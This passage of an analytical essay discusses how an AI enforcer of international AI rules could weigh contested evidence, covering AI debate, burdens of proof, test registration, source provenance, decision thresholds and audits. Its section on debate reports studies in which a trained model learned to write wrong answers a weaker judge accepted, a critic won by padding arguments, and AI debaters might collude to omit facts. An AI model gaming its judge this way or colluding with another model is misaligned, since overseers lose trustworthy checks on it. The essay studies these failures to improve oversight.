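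Suttle reports that the stronger advocate in a pair typically won between 58% and 71% of the time. The strongest advocate beat the weakest from 63% to more than 90% of the time, depending on the judge. Each advocate argued a randomly assigned side, so the merits of the cases can't explain the difference.

These were close cases, and a skilled advocate would probably matter less if the evidence clearly favoured one side. Nobody knows whether human judges would have been harder to sway. Still, an enforcer that behaved like these models would favour whichever government could afford the best AI. The enforcer could give both sides the same AI advocate, which would even out their skill but not their knowledge.

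### Equal slots instead of equal time

Giving each side equal space can mislead a reader who doesn't correct for selection, even though it may seem fair. In Cao and Sun's example, a fifth of the observations are 9s and the rest are 4s, so the true average is 5, but showing equal numbers of each gave an average of 6.5.

Their solution is to give the sides equal opportunities and let unused ones expire. Say each side owns 100 studies, and an organiser assigns one slot to each study before anyone knows the results. An owner can leave a slot empty but can't put anything else in it. The side that wants a high number fills 20 slots with 9s and leaves 80 empty. The other side fills 80 slots with 4s and leaves 20 empty. The displayed average is then

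(20 × 9 + 80 × 4) / 100 = 5

Both sides have hidden everything that hurts them, and the reader has still reached the right answer. The expiry rule is essential to this, because if each side could use the space from its empty slots for the results it does show, the 9s would take up half of the display again and the average would return to 6.5.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The reader averages whatever is on display and draws no conclusion from empty slots.
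- The two sides want opposite things, and neither can fake a result.
- Both draw their studies from the same population, and each has a large number of them.
- The organiser fixes the list of studies and the prominence of each one in advance, and nobody can add or substitute studies later.

If the sides have different kinds of evidence, equal slots can give the wrong answer. Suppose the first side's studies vary more, with a fifth at 13 and the rest at 3. Their average is still 5, but with equal slots the reader sees 20 results of 13 and 80 of 4, which average 5.8. To bring the average back to 5, the organiser would have to give the first side only a third of the total exposure. Cao and Sun show that the side with the larger favourable deviations should generally get less than half. An organiser who doesn't yet know the truth may be unable to find a split that works in every case.

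Equal slots also leave the answer less precise than full disclosure would. Cao and Sun calculate that the answer's variance is 25% higher in large samples when the evidence is spread evenly over a range.

A more sceptical enforcer could do better than the reader in this model. If it knew that every result was either 9 or 4, it could infer that each empty slot on the first side was a withheld 4. The expiring slots are therefore most useful for protecting an enforcer from its own selection neglect. They would suit safety tests that laboratories plan months ahead, but not tips from informants, which nobody can list in advance.

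### AI systems that debate each other

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, so that people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. They supported the idea with an analogy to complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) explains that if both debaters play optimally, a judge with limited time could correctly answer questions in PSPACE, a very large class of problems that may take vastly longer to solve directly.

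The benefit is easiest to see when a flaw is hard to find but easy to check. In the earlier example, a laboratory submitted 400 simulations, four of them seriously flawed, and an enforcer that could rerun only 20 would probably miss all four. An opponent with enough computing power could rerun all 400 and name one flawed simulation, and the enforcer would then have to rerun only that one.

Early experiments with debate had mixed results. It helped in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), where the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. It was less reliable when the judge had the same information as the debaters, as in some tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Some of the early success therefore seems to have come from debaters quoting hidden evidence to the judge.

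Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed that advantage by letting the judge see the whole problem. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them, though five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Letting the two sides rebut each other had no measurable benefit, so an enforcer might get most of the benefit from a single independent critique.

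The strongest result so far comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), which trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker Gemini model accepted its answers. Without an opponent, the model being trained learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. When the researchers also trained it to critique its own solutions, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, about 45% of the improvement from training on the correct answers.

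The critic could exploit the judge too. In preliminary trials without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every case, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues solved this with limits of up to 150 words, though they acknowledge that short critiques leave little room for nuance. An enforcer with the same weakness would need to limit how much each side could submit, and might then miss a complicated but valid objection.

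Human judges may gain more from debate than weaker AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about obscure scientific and technological developments. Judges chose between two statements before and after the debate. The table gives some of the results.

| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
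|---|---|---|
| Individual people, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Individual people, after hearing one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people using weighted votes, after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

People started with low scores partly because the researchers arranged for about half of them to hold a false belief about the topic. A score of 57.6% is still not much better than guessing. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 was not quite statistically significant. Both AI judges knew far more than the people at the start, so they had less to learn. Neither AI judge is close to the best models of late 2026.

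A less combative format may work better for weak judges. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers work together to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that the judge can check. This improved judges' accuracy by an average of 12.9 percentage points over standard debate. Governments accusing each other of treaty violations might cooperate less readily, but an enforcer could have its own AI systems do this instead.

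### When neither debater has the missing evidence

Debate can't supply a fact that neither debater knows. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) states the condition formally for a judge who makes perfect use of information. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *X*₀ what the judge already has, and *M* the debaters' messages. Debate can improve the decision only if

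*I*(*Y*; *M* | *X*₀) > 0

which means that the messages tell the judge something about the answer that the judge didn't already have. A related result appears in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026). Under certain symmetric conditions, when AI models revise their answers after seeing one another's, discussion leaves the expected probability of a correct answer unchanged.

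Suppose two debaters receive the same file on an accused laboratory, and the file supports a 0.4 probability of a breach. If the enforcer had misread the file and started at 0.7, a good debate could bring its estimate down to 0.4. But if the laboratory's deleted logs would settle the matter, more debate about the file won't get the enforcer closer to the truth. A debater might notice that the March logs are missing and suggest who could have a copy, but somebody would still have to get it.

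Sometimes both debaters know the missing fact and neither mentions it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* cautions that it hasn't shown that debate extracts everything the debaters know. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) notes that the simple form of debate assumes the two sides will actually oppose each other. Experimenters can instruct two copies of a model to disagree, but if the copies shared a goal of their own, both might leave out the same inconvenient fact. An enforcer that used AI debaters would have to guard against collusion between them as well as between governments.

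### An advocate for absent interests

Many countries pay for lawyers to defend people who can't afford them. An enforcer could have a similar public office, with one team to represent people endangered by violations and another to represent accused states or laboratories that lack money or expertise. In the earlier example, a public body could easily justify spending $1 million to uncover a $1 billion danger, even though no individual would spend that much.

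Nobody has tested such an office with an AI enforcer, so its value can only be inferred. It should help most when the evidence is available but nobody has a strong enough reason to look for it. It could also reduce differences in skill if its advocates had models and computing budgets that matched the richest party's.

The office would need access to confidential evidence as well as money. An advocate that could read only public documents would know less about a secret training run than the laboratory, its competitors and several governments. The office would need the right to request logs and commission tests, but states would be reluctant to grant that right to a body whose job was to argue against them.

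Under Dewatripont and Tirole's logic, each team would earn a reward when it wins. But a team that designed its own tests and earned a bonus for every intervention might, like Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, aim for tests just convincing enough to trigger action. A fixed budget would weaken that temptation, but also the incentive to search. A defence team with equal access would help, because it could run a second test before the enforcer acted.

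A council of states that wanted to avoid scrutiny could weaken the public advocate by cutting its budget or appointing a director who rarely investigated. This might be easier than deceiving the enforcer, and outsiders could think nobody was breaking the rules.

If the enforcer had broad powers, it would be difficult to decide what absent people want. Future generations might want both protection from dangerous AI and the medicines AI could discover, and an advocate would have to guess how they would balance the two. If the enforcer applied only a short list of factual rules, the advocate could avoid most of this guessing and concentrate on whether somebody had exceeded the agreed limit.

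Builders could test a public advocate before relying on one. They could hide decisive evidence in invented case files, give the advocate access to some of the files, and measure how often the enforcer reached the decision that full information would support.

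## Rules on proof, disclosure and the weight of sources

Even a well-funded public advocate can do little if a laboratory may withhold its logs, or if a government does not have to disclose how many tests it ran. The enforcer could address this by setting rules for what parties must submit and how much weight each submission gets, but most such rules also exclude some honest evidence.

### The burden of proof

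One sensible principle is to put the burden of proof on whoever can most easily produce the evidence. A laboratory can hand over its own computing logs, so it should have to. A government that submits an alarm knows how many tests it ran, so it should have to account for all of them. But no laboratory can prove that it has no hidden data centre anywhere in the world, so the accuser should have to prove that one exists. Otherwise a rival could set a laboratory an impossible task just by accusing it.

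This rule works against selective disclosure, because a party that withholds evidence loses the point. It can also punish innocent parties that have no records. Hart, Kremer and Perry (2015), in *Evidence Games*, give an example in which a dean wants to pay a professor what the professor is worth. Half of all professors have no evidence of their worth, which averages 60. A quarter can prove that they are worth 90, and a quarter have evidence that they are worth only 30. As with the laboratories whose meters might have failed, those with bad evidence stay silent, so the dean pays every silent professor the group's average:

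(50 × 60 + 25 × 30) / 75 = 50

The professors without evidence lose 10 each, although they have hidden nothing.

Hart and colleagues conclude that courts should be allowed to draw adverse inferences from silence. American law forbids this when a defendant refuses to give information, while a 1994 English law allows it in some circumstances. Hart and colleagues consider only the accuracy of decisions, but a right to silence may have other purposes, such as protecting people from coercion. Those purposes matter less when the silent party is a state or a large company.

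An enforcer that makes yes-or-no decisions can do more harm than the dean. Suppose it has accused 100 large laboratories and 100 small ones, and 20 in each group are guilty. It intervenes against every laboratory that can't produce clean logs. None of the guilty laboratories can produce them. Among the innocent laboratories, 5% of the large ones and 30% of the small ones can't either, because they lost their logs or never kept any.

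| Laboratories | Guilty, no clean logs | Innocent, no logs | Probability of a breach, given no clean logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 20 | 4 | 0.83 |
| Small | 20 | 24 | 0.45 |
| Both groups together | 40 | 28 | 0.59 |

With an action threshold of 0.8, the rule makes sense for large laboratories but not for small ones. The enforcer could require logs only from large laboratories, but violators might then split their work among small ones. Giving small laboratories free tamper-proof recorders would be better if the enforcer could afford it. The enforcer could also respond to missing logs with an inspection instead of a penalty.

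### Registering tests in advance

Compulsory registration would reveal the 19 tests that the rival government hid when it submitted its only alarm. Each source would have to describe a test before running it and file the result by a deadline, and the enforcer would count a missing result against the source.

Medicine has tried registration on a large scale. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin studied 55 large trials of treatments for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, the year a public American trial registry opened, 17 found a significant benefit. Only 2 of the 25 published later did. Registration probably explains part of the drop, because researchers could no longer quietly pick a different outcome once they had seen the data. But other things changed too, and better standard care may have made it harder for new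 treatments to show a benefit.

Compliance has been poor. In 2020, Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre reported on 4,209 trials whose results had to be posted on the registry under US law. Only 41% had results posted within the one-year deadline, and 64% had results posted at all. Researchers who register a trial don't always keep to their plans, either. In 2009, Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues examined 147 adequately registered trials and found that the published main outcome differed from the registered one in 46 of them. An AI enforcer could easily compare every result with its registration and reject any that don't match, which journals often failed to do.

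Registration also has a loophole, because a rival can try out methods in secret before registering one. Suppose it has 20 methods of analysing heat from a building, and each has a 5% chance of misreading a particular innocent site in the same way every time. The rival has a 64% chance of finding at least one that raises a false alarm, the same chance as when it hid the failed tests, and it can then register that method.

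The enforcer could close this loophole by requiring the rival to list all its methods, then picking one at random. An innocent site's risk of a false alarm would return to 5%. The rival could still add extra methods that favored its case, so the enforcer would need some control over which methods were listed.

Sources might gain from giving up the choice of which evidence to present. Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026), in *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, model a party that picks one policy from several workable ones and proposes it to someone who often can't evaluate it. In their main example, the proposer has eight policies to choose from and the other party can judge the proposal only a quarter of the time. About 84% of proposals would benefit both sides, but the other party is so wary of cherry-picking that it accepts only 34%. If the policy were chosen at random instead, the proposer's average payoff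 would rise from 0.58 to 0.90 and the other party's from 0.10 to 1.03. The model is about policies rather than evidence, but a laboratory that proposes its own safety test faces similar suspicion.

None of this helps with tips from informants, because nobody can register in advance what an informant will happen to see. Registration could also reveal a government's surveillance methods, unless the enforcer kept the register confidential.

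### Provenance and counting copies once

Provenance is the record of where a piece of evidence came from and who handled it. An enforcer could require every source to declare the origin of its information, and count reports with the same origin as one. This would stop a group from turning one doubtful tip into several apparent confirmations.

How the enforcer counts sources strongly affects which claims it accepts. Metales and colleagues simulated a stream of news in which half the true claims came from a single original source. Some lies came with ten lightly edited copies, some with ten reworded copies, and some from two outlets that had agreed on the lie but wrote separately. Software grouped reports it recognised as copies. The table shows the share of claims accepted under four rules, two of which used the language model phi4 as a judge.

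| Rule | True claims | Lies with edited copies | Lies with reworded copies | Lies from two colluding outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept after three reports | 25% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Accept after two apparent origins | 50% | 57% | 100% | 100% |
| phi4 judges all the reports | 51% | 57% | 67% | 60% |
| phi4 judges one report per apparent origin | 50% | 33% | 67% | 60% |

Requiring three reports worked very badly. The rule accepted every copied lie and rejected three quarters of the true claims, and it stopped the colluding outlets only because there were two of them. Requiring two origins could also be beaten, because the software recognised only 92% of edited copies and one missed copy was enough to look like a second origin. The chance of missing at least one of ten copies is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%. With 30 copies it would be 92%, so a liar could beat the rule by sending more copies.

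Removing copies before a judge weighs the evidence worked better. Across four models, it lowered the acceptance rate for copied lies by 10 to 24 percentage points and the rate for true claims by at most 4.2 points.

Reworded copies need a different detector. Metales and colleagues built one that checks whether a later report contains any names, dates or figures missing from the earlier one. It caught 91% of rewrites by the language model phi4 and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports, but it caught only 74% of rewrites when phi4 added invented details.

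Sources know more about their own evidence than any detector does, so the enforcer should make them declare where it came from and penalise false declarations. It could treat reports whose origin is undeclared as copies of one another. An intelligence agency with its own informant would then have to reveal something about the informant or let its report count for less. The enforcer would also have to interpret the declarations correctly, since some language models reject a story altogether when told that reports of it share an origin.

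### Scoring sources on past accuracy

If a source makes many predictions, the enforcer can check them later and give more weight to accurate sources. A good scoring rule rewards a source for reporting what it believes. One common rule penalizes the source by (*r* − *x*)², where *r* is the source's reported probability of a breach and *x* is 1 if there was a breach and 0 if there wasn't.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 0.3 probability that a laboratory is in breach. Its expected penalty for reporting 0.3 is

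0.3 × (0.3 − 1)² + 0.7 × (0.3 − 0)² = 0.21

If the government reports 0.9 instead, its expected penalty is 0.57, which is 0.36 higher than if it reports honestly. The honest report has the lowest expected penalty, but the government also cares about what the enforcer does. If each point of penalty costs it $100 million, exaggerating costs $36 million on average, which is cheap if the intervention would cripple a competitor worth billions.

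A patient source can also build up trust and then spend it on one decisive lie. Suppose the enforcer starts with no opinion about a source and calculates the likelihood ratio of its next accusation as

(true reports + 1) / (false reports + 1)

A government could file 30 true reports about minor violations that it doesn't care about, giving it a ratio of 31, above the 16 it needs. It could then falsely accuse its main rival, and the enforcer would intervene. If the enforcer later discovered the lie, the ratio would fall to 31/2, or 15.5. One more true report would bring it back to 16. Under this formula, a source that keeps its ratio at 16 can offset each new lie with 16 true reports.

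The formula is wrong because it assumes that a source is equally honest about everything. The enforcer could score reports on minor and major matters separately, but there may be too few major cases to judge a source's honesty on them.

A cap on the weight of any single source would be more reliable. If each source's likelihood ratio were capped at 4, one accusation would raise the probability from 0.2 to at most 0.5, and a second independent source would be needed to reach 0.8. But a lone government with a true warning couldn't trigger an intervention, no matter how good its record was. The cap should therefore apply to claims that the enforcer has to take on trust, not to evidence that it can verify.

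Setting the starting weight for new sources is also difficult. If it is low, a small state may go unheard in its first real emergency, but a high starting weight lets a government with a bad record escape that record by sending its reports through a new organisation.

### Limits on length

Page limits would prevent a wealthy party from hiding a damaging fact in a long submission, and word limits helped an AI judge that favoured long arguments. But limits can also prevent an innocent party from proving its case.

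Suppose a laboratory has 12 monthly logs and may submit only three. A laboratory that broke the rules in a single month can submit three clean logs, just as an innocent one would, so the enforcer can't tell them apart. All 12 logs would have shown which one was guilty. If the enforcer picked three months at random, it would catch the guilty laboratory a quarter of the time. Limits on submissions therefore make more sense for arguments than for records, and the enforcer should be able to choose which records it reads. An AI that can read everything has little reason to limit records, unless it also has to rerun experiments to check them.

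### Higher thresholds for irreversible action

Different interventions do different amounts of harm, so they should have different thresholds. If a missed breach does 1 unit of harm and a wrongful intervention does *c* units, the threshold is *c* / (1 + *c*). The harm values in this table are invented, and each row assumes that the only alternative is to do nothing and that the intervention would stop a real breach.

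| Intervention | Cost if wrongful | Threshold | Likelihood ratio needed from a prior of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise inspection | 0.25 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Temporary shutdown | 1 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Destruction of computers | 4 | 0.8 | 16 |
| Attack that might kill people | 49 | 0.98 | 196 |

States would have to agree on how bad each error is, since evidence can't determine this. Ideally, they would agree before they know which of them will be accused.

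Higher thresholds of proof protect against all three channels of informational capture, because misleading tips, selected data and designed tests must be stronger to meet them. Higher thresholds also let more violators escape, which is a serious drawback when the violation is irreversible, as with the release of a virus.

Requiring less proof for milder measures also makes the enforcer easier to manipulate. A rival that can design the test could get the enforcer to temporarily shut down 40 of every 100 accused laboratories, and half of those shut down would be innocent. That may be enough for a rival that only wants to delay a competitor by a few months. Compensation for wrongful shutdowns would reduce the harm to innocent laboratories. Making the accuser pay it would discourage weak accusations, but it would also discourage poor states from making true ones.

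### When binding itself to a rule helps the enforcer

All these rules restrict what the enforcer may do after seeing the evidence. A human official might abandon a published rule when it seems to give the wrong answer. Builders could make an AI enforcer follow the rule anyway, but this safeguard would be only as reliable as the controls on who can change the enforcer's software.

Economists call such a binding promise commitment, and it can't hurt a perfect reasoner, who could always promise to do what it would have done anyway. Hart and colleagues prove that in an important class of cases it doesn't help either. They compare a decision-maker who announces a rule before seeing the evidence with one who simply responds to the evidence as well as possible, and find that both reach the same outcome. Their theorem has four main assumptions:

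- The source already has its evidence. It can show all or part of it but can't fake any.
- The source always wants the same thing, such as the highest possible salary, whatever the truth is.
- For any beliefs about the source, the decision-maker has one ideal decision, and decisions get steadily worse the further they are from it.
- The source leans slightly towards revealing everything when it has nothing to gain by hiding it.

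The dean's problem shows why. The dean would like to identify professors who have bad evidence and pay them less than those who have none. But professors with bad evidence will reveal it only if they earn at least as much as they would by staying silent. To get them to reveal it, the dean would have to pay people worth 30 at least as much as people worth 60, which defeats the purpose.

*Mechanisms with Evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2019) extends the result to several parties. In one example, a manager has to give an unpleasant task to one of several employees, each of whom may have evidence about how well they would do it. An enforcer with one inspection team and several suspect laboratories has a similar problem. In the paper's model, the decision-maker gains nothing by committing to a rule in advance or by choosing at random. The model also covers cases where some parties want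 the task and others want to avoid it.

They assume that each party's evidence is about itself, that one party's private information reveals nothing about another's, and that there is no limit on what anyone can submit. The result therefore applies much better to laboratories defending themselves than to a rival's dossier about one of them, since the dossier and the laboratory's logs concern the same facts. A page limit would also violate the assumptions, although Hart and colleagues note earlier work by Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein that covers such limits when the decision is yes or no. In that case, a decision-maker can still get the best outcome without committing to a rule in advance, but worse outcomes are also possible. Publishing a rule might help because everyone would then know which outcome to expect.

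Commitment does help outside these conditions, in at least four ways that matter for an enforcer.

A promise about how the enforcer will respond can make vague warnings precise. Without such a promise, the enforcer's average squared error was 0.031 when a source wanted every response to be 0.1 too strong. If the enforcer promises to add 0.1 to whatever severity the source reports, the source gets exactly what it wants by telling the truth, and the error falls to 0.01. Hart and colleagues give a version with a bias of 0.25, in which the error falls from 1/12 to 1/16. The enforcer has to keep its promise even though, once it knows the truth, it would rather respond less strongly. Such a promise doesn't help with every decision. In the yes-or-no example, a source that considered both errors equally bad could never persuade the enforcer to act. If the enforcer promised to do whatever that source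 said, its expected loss would rise from 0.5 to 0.625.

Committing to a rule in advance can encourage confessions. Hancart (2025), in *The (No) Value of Commitment*, gives an example that works like a plea bargain. One type of agent can prove a fact that counts against it, and likes a middling outcome nearly as much as the best one. The decision-maker promises a middling outcome to anyone who provides this proof and gives everyone else a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, so the agent is willing to reveal the damaging fact. Without commitment, the decision-maker would impose the worst outcome once it saw the proof, so nobody would come forward. An enforcer could similarly promise lighter penalties to laboratories that report their own breaches. But the gamble in the example also falls on agents with nothing to confess, and it would be hard to defend an enforcer that shut down silent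 laboratories at random.

Committing to a rule in advance can lead sources to design better tests, as the promise to act only at a probability of 0.99 did. The theorems don't cover this case because they take the evidence as given. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) distinguishes earlier work, in which a source has evidence from the start, from its own model, in which the source decides what to look for.

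Committing to a rule in advance can also make threats of inspection believable. If the threat keeps every laboratory honest, each inspection seems like a waste of money, and an enforcer that decided case by case would be tempted to skip it. Ben-Porath and colleagues caution that their result on commitment may not apply to a decision-maker who pays to check claims.

The theorems also assume that the decision-maker draws the right conclusion from everything it sees, including silence, which current language models don't do. A fixed rule for counting copies or weighing records could therefore protect the enforcer from its own mistakes, even where commitment has no strategic value.

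### Should the rules be public?

If the rules are public, an accused laboratory can challenge them, and it can object if the enforcer counts one informant twice or gives a hostile government too much weight. Other states can check that the threshold is the same for everyone. The benefits of commitment also depend on publication, because a promise can't influence sources who don't know about it.

The case for secrecy is that sources can tailor their evidence to a rule they know. If a rival knows that the threshold is 0.8, its best test flags five innocent laboratories in every 100 cases. If it instead thinks the threshold is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.95, a test that only just meets 0.8 will work half the time, producing 12.5 interventions per 100 cases on average. A test that meets 0.95 will always work and produce 21. The rival will choose the more accurate test, which flags only about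 one innocent laboratory per 100 cases.

The enforcer could get the same improvement by publishing a threshold of 0.95 and sticking to it. It would then have to ignore honest evidence that fell between 0.8 and 0.95, which it could sometimes act on if the threshold were secret. But a secret threshold could hide favouritism by the people who set it.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that decision-makers exaggerate the danger of gaming, sometimes to avoid scrutiny of their own work. They say disclosure makes gaming a serious risk only when four conditions hold. The system must measure something that only loosely matches what it is meant to judge. People must be able to change what it measures, and the change must be worth the effort and expense. The change must also improve their result without making them more deserving of it.

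One of their examples is an employer that wants staff devoted to community service. If it looks for applicants who have volunteered for ten hours, anyone can qualify in a weekend. If it looks for five years of volunteering at ten hours a week, it can safely publish the rule, because hardly anyone would do that much just to get the job. They acknowledge exceptions, such as when the police identify gang members by watching who enters a hideout, and the gang can avoid detection by moving once it finds out.

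By this test, an enforcer could publish most of its rules. A laboratory that stays below the limit on training runs because it knows the limit is obeying the law, and if it keeps better logs because missing logs count against it, that is also a good result. The enforcer would have reason to withhold the details of the software that detects reworded copies, since a source that knew them could add just enough invented names to get past it. It would also have reason to withhold which months' logs it will read.

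Cofone and Strandburg point out that disclosure can be partial. The public could see the parts of a system that nobody can game, while an oversight body sees everything. For an AI enforcer, I would make the thresholds, burdens of proof and registration duties public.

They also recommend publishing how often a system makes each kind of error and whether the errors fall more heavily on some groups, because this information would barely help anyone game the system. If an enforcer wrongly intervened against one country's laboratories three times as often as against another's, its operators would have to explain why. But someone would first have to find out which interventions were wrongful, and nobody can tell that from the enforcer's own records if the evidence in them was misleading.

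## Independent observation and audits

Finding out which interventions were wrongful requires inspecting the laboratories directly. An enforcer could do this before it acts, using its own inspectors and sensors. An inspection adds evidence to *E* that no interested party selected, whereas weighing the evidence better only changes how the enforcer gets from *E* to a decision.

Independent observation matters because an enforcer that weighs its evidence perfectly can still be steered. If a rival designs the only test and the enforcer has no other evidence, the rival can get it to intervene in up to 25 of every 100 cases, five of them wrongly.

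### Inspecting after every alarm

Suppose the enforcer inspects every laboratory that the rival's test flags. The inspection detects 90% of breaches and wrongly reports a breach at 10% of innocent laboratories. As before, 20 of every 100 accused laboratories are in breach, and the test flags all 20 of them and five of the 80 innocent ones. The enforcer still acts when the probability of a breach reaches 0.8.

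An alarm raises the odds of a breach to 4:1. If the inspection also finds a breach, that finding has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the odds rise to 36:1, a probability of 0.97. If the inspection finds nothing, the probability falls to 0.31. The enforcer therefore acts only when the inspection confirms the alarm. It stops 18 of the 20 violators, and its wrongful interventions fall from 5% of cases to 5% × 0.1 = 0.5%.

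But the rival can now use weaker alarms. The alarm and the inspection together need a likelihood ratio of 16, and the inspection supplies 9, so the alarm needs only 16/9. A test that flags every violator and 9/16 of innocent laboratories meets this requirement. It flags 45 innocent laboratories, and the inspection wrongly confirms 4.5 of them, so wrongful interventions return to 4.5% of cases. The enforcer also misses two violators. Its total loss is 4.5 × 4 + 2 = 20 units, the same as if it had no evidence at all.

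Reducing the inspection's false positives may not help. Suppose the inspection detects a share *d* of breaches and wrongly accuses a share *f* of innocent laboratories. The rival can then flag a share *d*/(16*f*) of the innocent laboratories, which leads to

80 × *d*/(16*f*) × *f* = 5*d*

wrongful interventions per 100 cases. The false-positive rate cancels out because the rival makes up for a stricter inspection by raising more alarms. It can keep doing this until it has flagged every innocent laboratory, which happens when *d*/*f* reaches 16.

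An inspection with 99% detection and 1% false positives has a ratio of 99, well past that point. If the rival flags all 100 laboratories, the inspection wrongly confirms 80 × 0.01 = 0.8 of them on average. The rival could do slightly better with two grades of alarm, but wrongful interventions would stay below 1% of cases.

The table compares these inspections with the rough check from the earlier discussion of designed tests. That check flags 80% of violators and 20% of innocent laboratories. All figures in the table are per 100 cases.

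| Inspection (detection / false positives) | Wrongful interventions before the rival adapts | Wrongful interventions after | Violators missed after | Enforcer's loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| 80% / 20% | 1 | 1.25 | 0 | 5 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.5 | 4.5 | 2 | 20 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.03 | 3.4 |

Once the rival has adapted, the enforcer does better with the rough check than with the 90% inspection. The rough check again leads the rival to design a more accurate test, but under the 90% inspection the rival gains more by sending many weak alarms and relying on the inspector's mistakes.

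Lukyanov and Safaryan (2025) find a related effect in *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification*. In their model, people can pay to check a claim perfectly, and cheaper checking can lead the persuader to publish less, leaving everyone worse informed. This happens only for some costs, and the persuader in the model pays for the information it publishes. They also discuss earlier work where, in the simplest cases, cheaper checking never hurts the person being persuaded. Builders of an enforcer should therefore test an inspection against a rival that adapts to it, because the inspection's accuracy alone doesn't show how well it will work.

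A second inspection would solve most of the problem in this example. If two teams each detected 90% of violators, had a 10% false-positive rate, and made independent errors, the rival would do best to return to its original test. Wrongful interventions would fall to 0.95 per 100 cases, and the enforcer would miss 0.2 violators.

These figures depend on several assumptions:

- The rival wants as many interventions as possible, whether or not the laboratories are guilty, and can design any test it likes.
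- It reports the results truthfully, and the enforcer knows how the test works.
- The rival knows how accurate the inspections are, and their mistakes are unrelated to the test's.
- The enforcer can inspect every flagged laboratory at no cost.

The third assumption could easily fail, because an innocent site with unusual cooling equipment might mislead both the test and the inspector. The fourth is also unrealistic, but relaxing it can help the enforcer. If the enforcer could inspect only 25 of the 65 alarms from the rival's weaker test, chosen at random, it would intervene in about nine cases instead of 22.5. The rival would then have a reason to send fewer, more accurate alarms.

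### Auditing at random

The enforcer can also audit the sources, by checking a random sample of their reports. This deters a false report if

audit probability × penalty > gain from the false report

Suppose a false accusation is worth 3 units to a government, as in the earlier example of costly warnings, and the enforcer audits one report in five. The penalty has to exceed 15 units to deter the lie, or 16.7 if an audit catches only 90% of false reports. If the audit finishes before the enforcer acts, a government that is caught gains nothing from the lie, so a penalty above 12 is enough with perfect audits.

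The condition is hard to meet because a small state with only 2 units to lose may be unable to pay the penalty, and a superpower may refuse to. The enforcer could instead stop acting on a dishonest government's unsupported reports, but this would hardly worry a government that already had what it wanted.

Random inspections can also reach laboratories that nobody has accused, including those in countries that the main suppliers of intelligence protect. But the enforcer would need to follow up positive findings carefully. If 2% of unaccused laboratories are in breach, and an inspection is right 90% of the time whether or not there is a breach, a positive finding raises the probability of a breach to only 16%.

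### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on audits of this kind was in the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires many highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. Auditors often charged less than it would cost to measure the pollution, which suggests that some of them didn't measure it.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to test a different system. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to it and made four changes:

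- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900. Factories under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
- Independent engineers repeated 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, known as back-checks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

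Under the old system, auditors routinely underreported pollution. For one important air pollutant, they reported that 7% of factories were over the legal limit, while back-checks found 59%. In addition, 73% of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The same audit firms reported higher pollution under the new system than under the old one, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest firms. But some false reporting continued. For the same air pollutant, 39% of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

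Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest factories released less water pollution. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues trace this to the regulator's penalties, which were severe mainly for factories far above the limit. The average fall depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old system, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves it.

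Because the changes were all introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each one mattered. But auditors reported more pollution once the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers doing the back-checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

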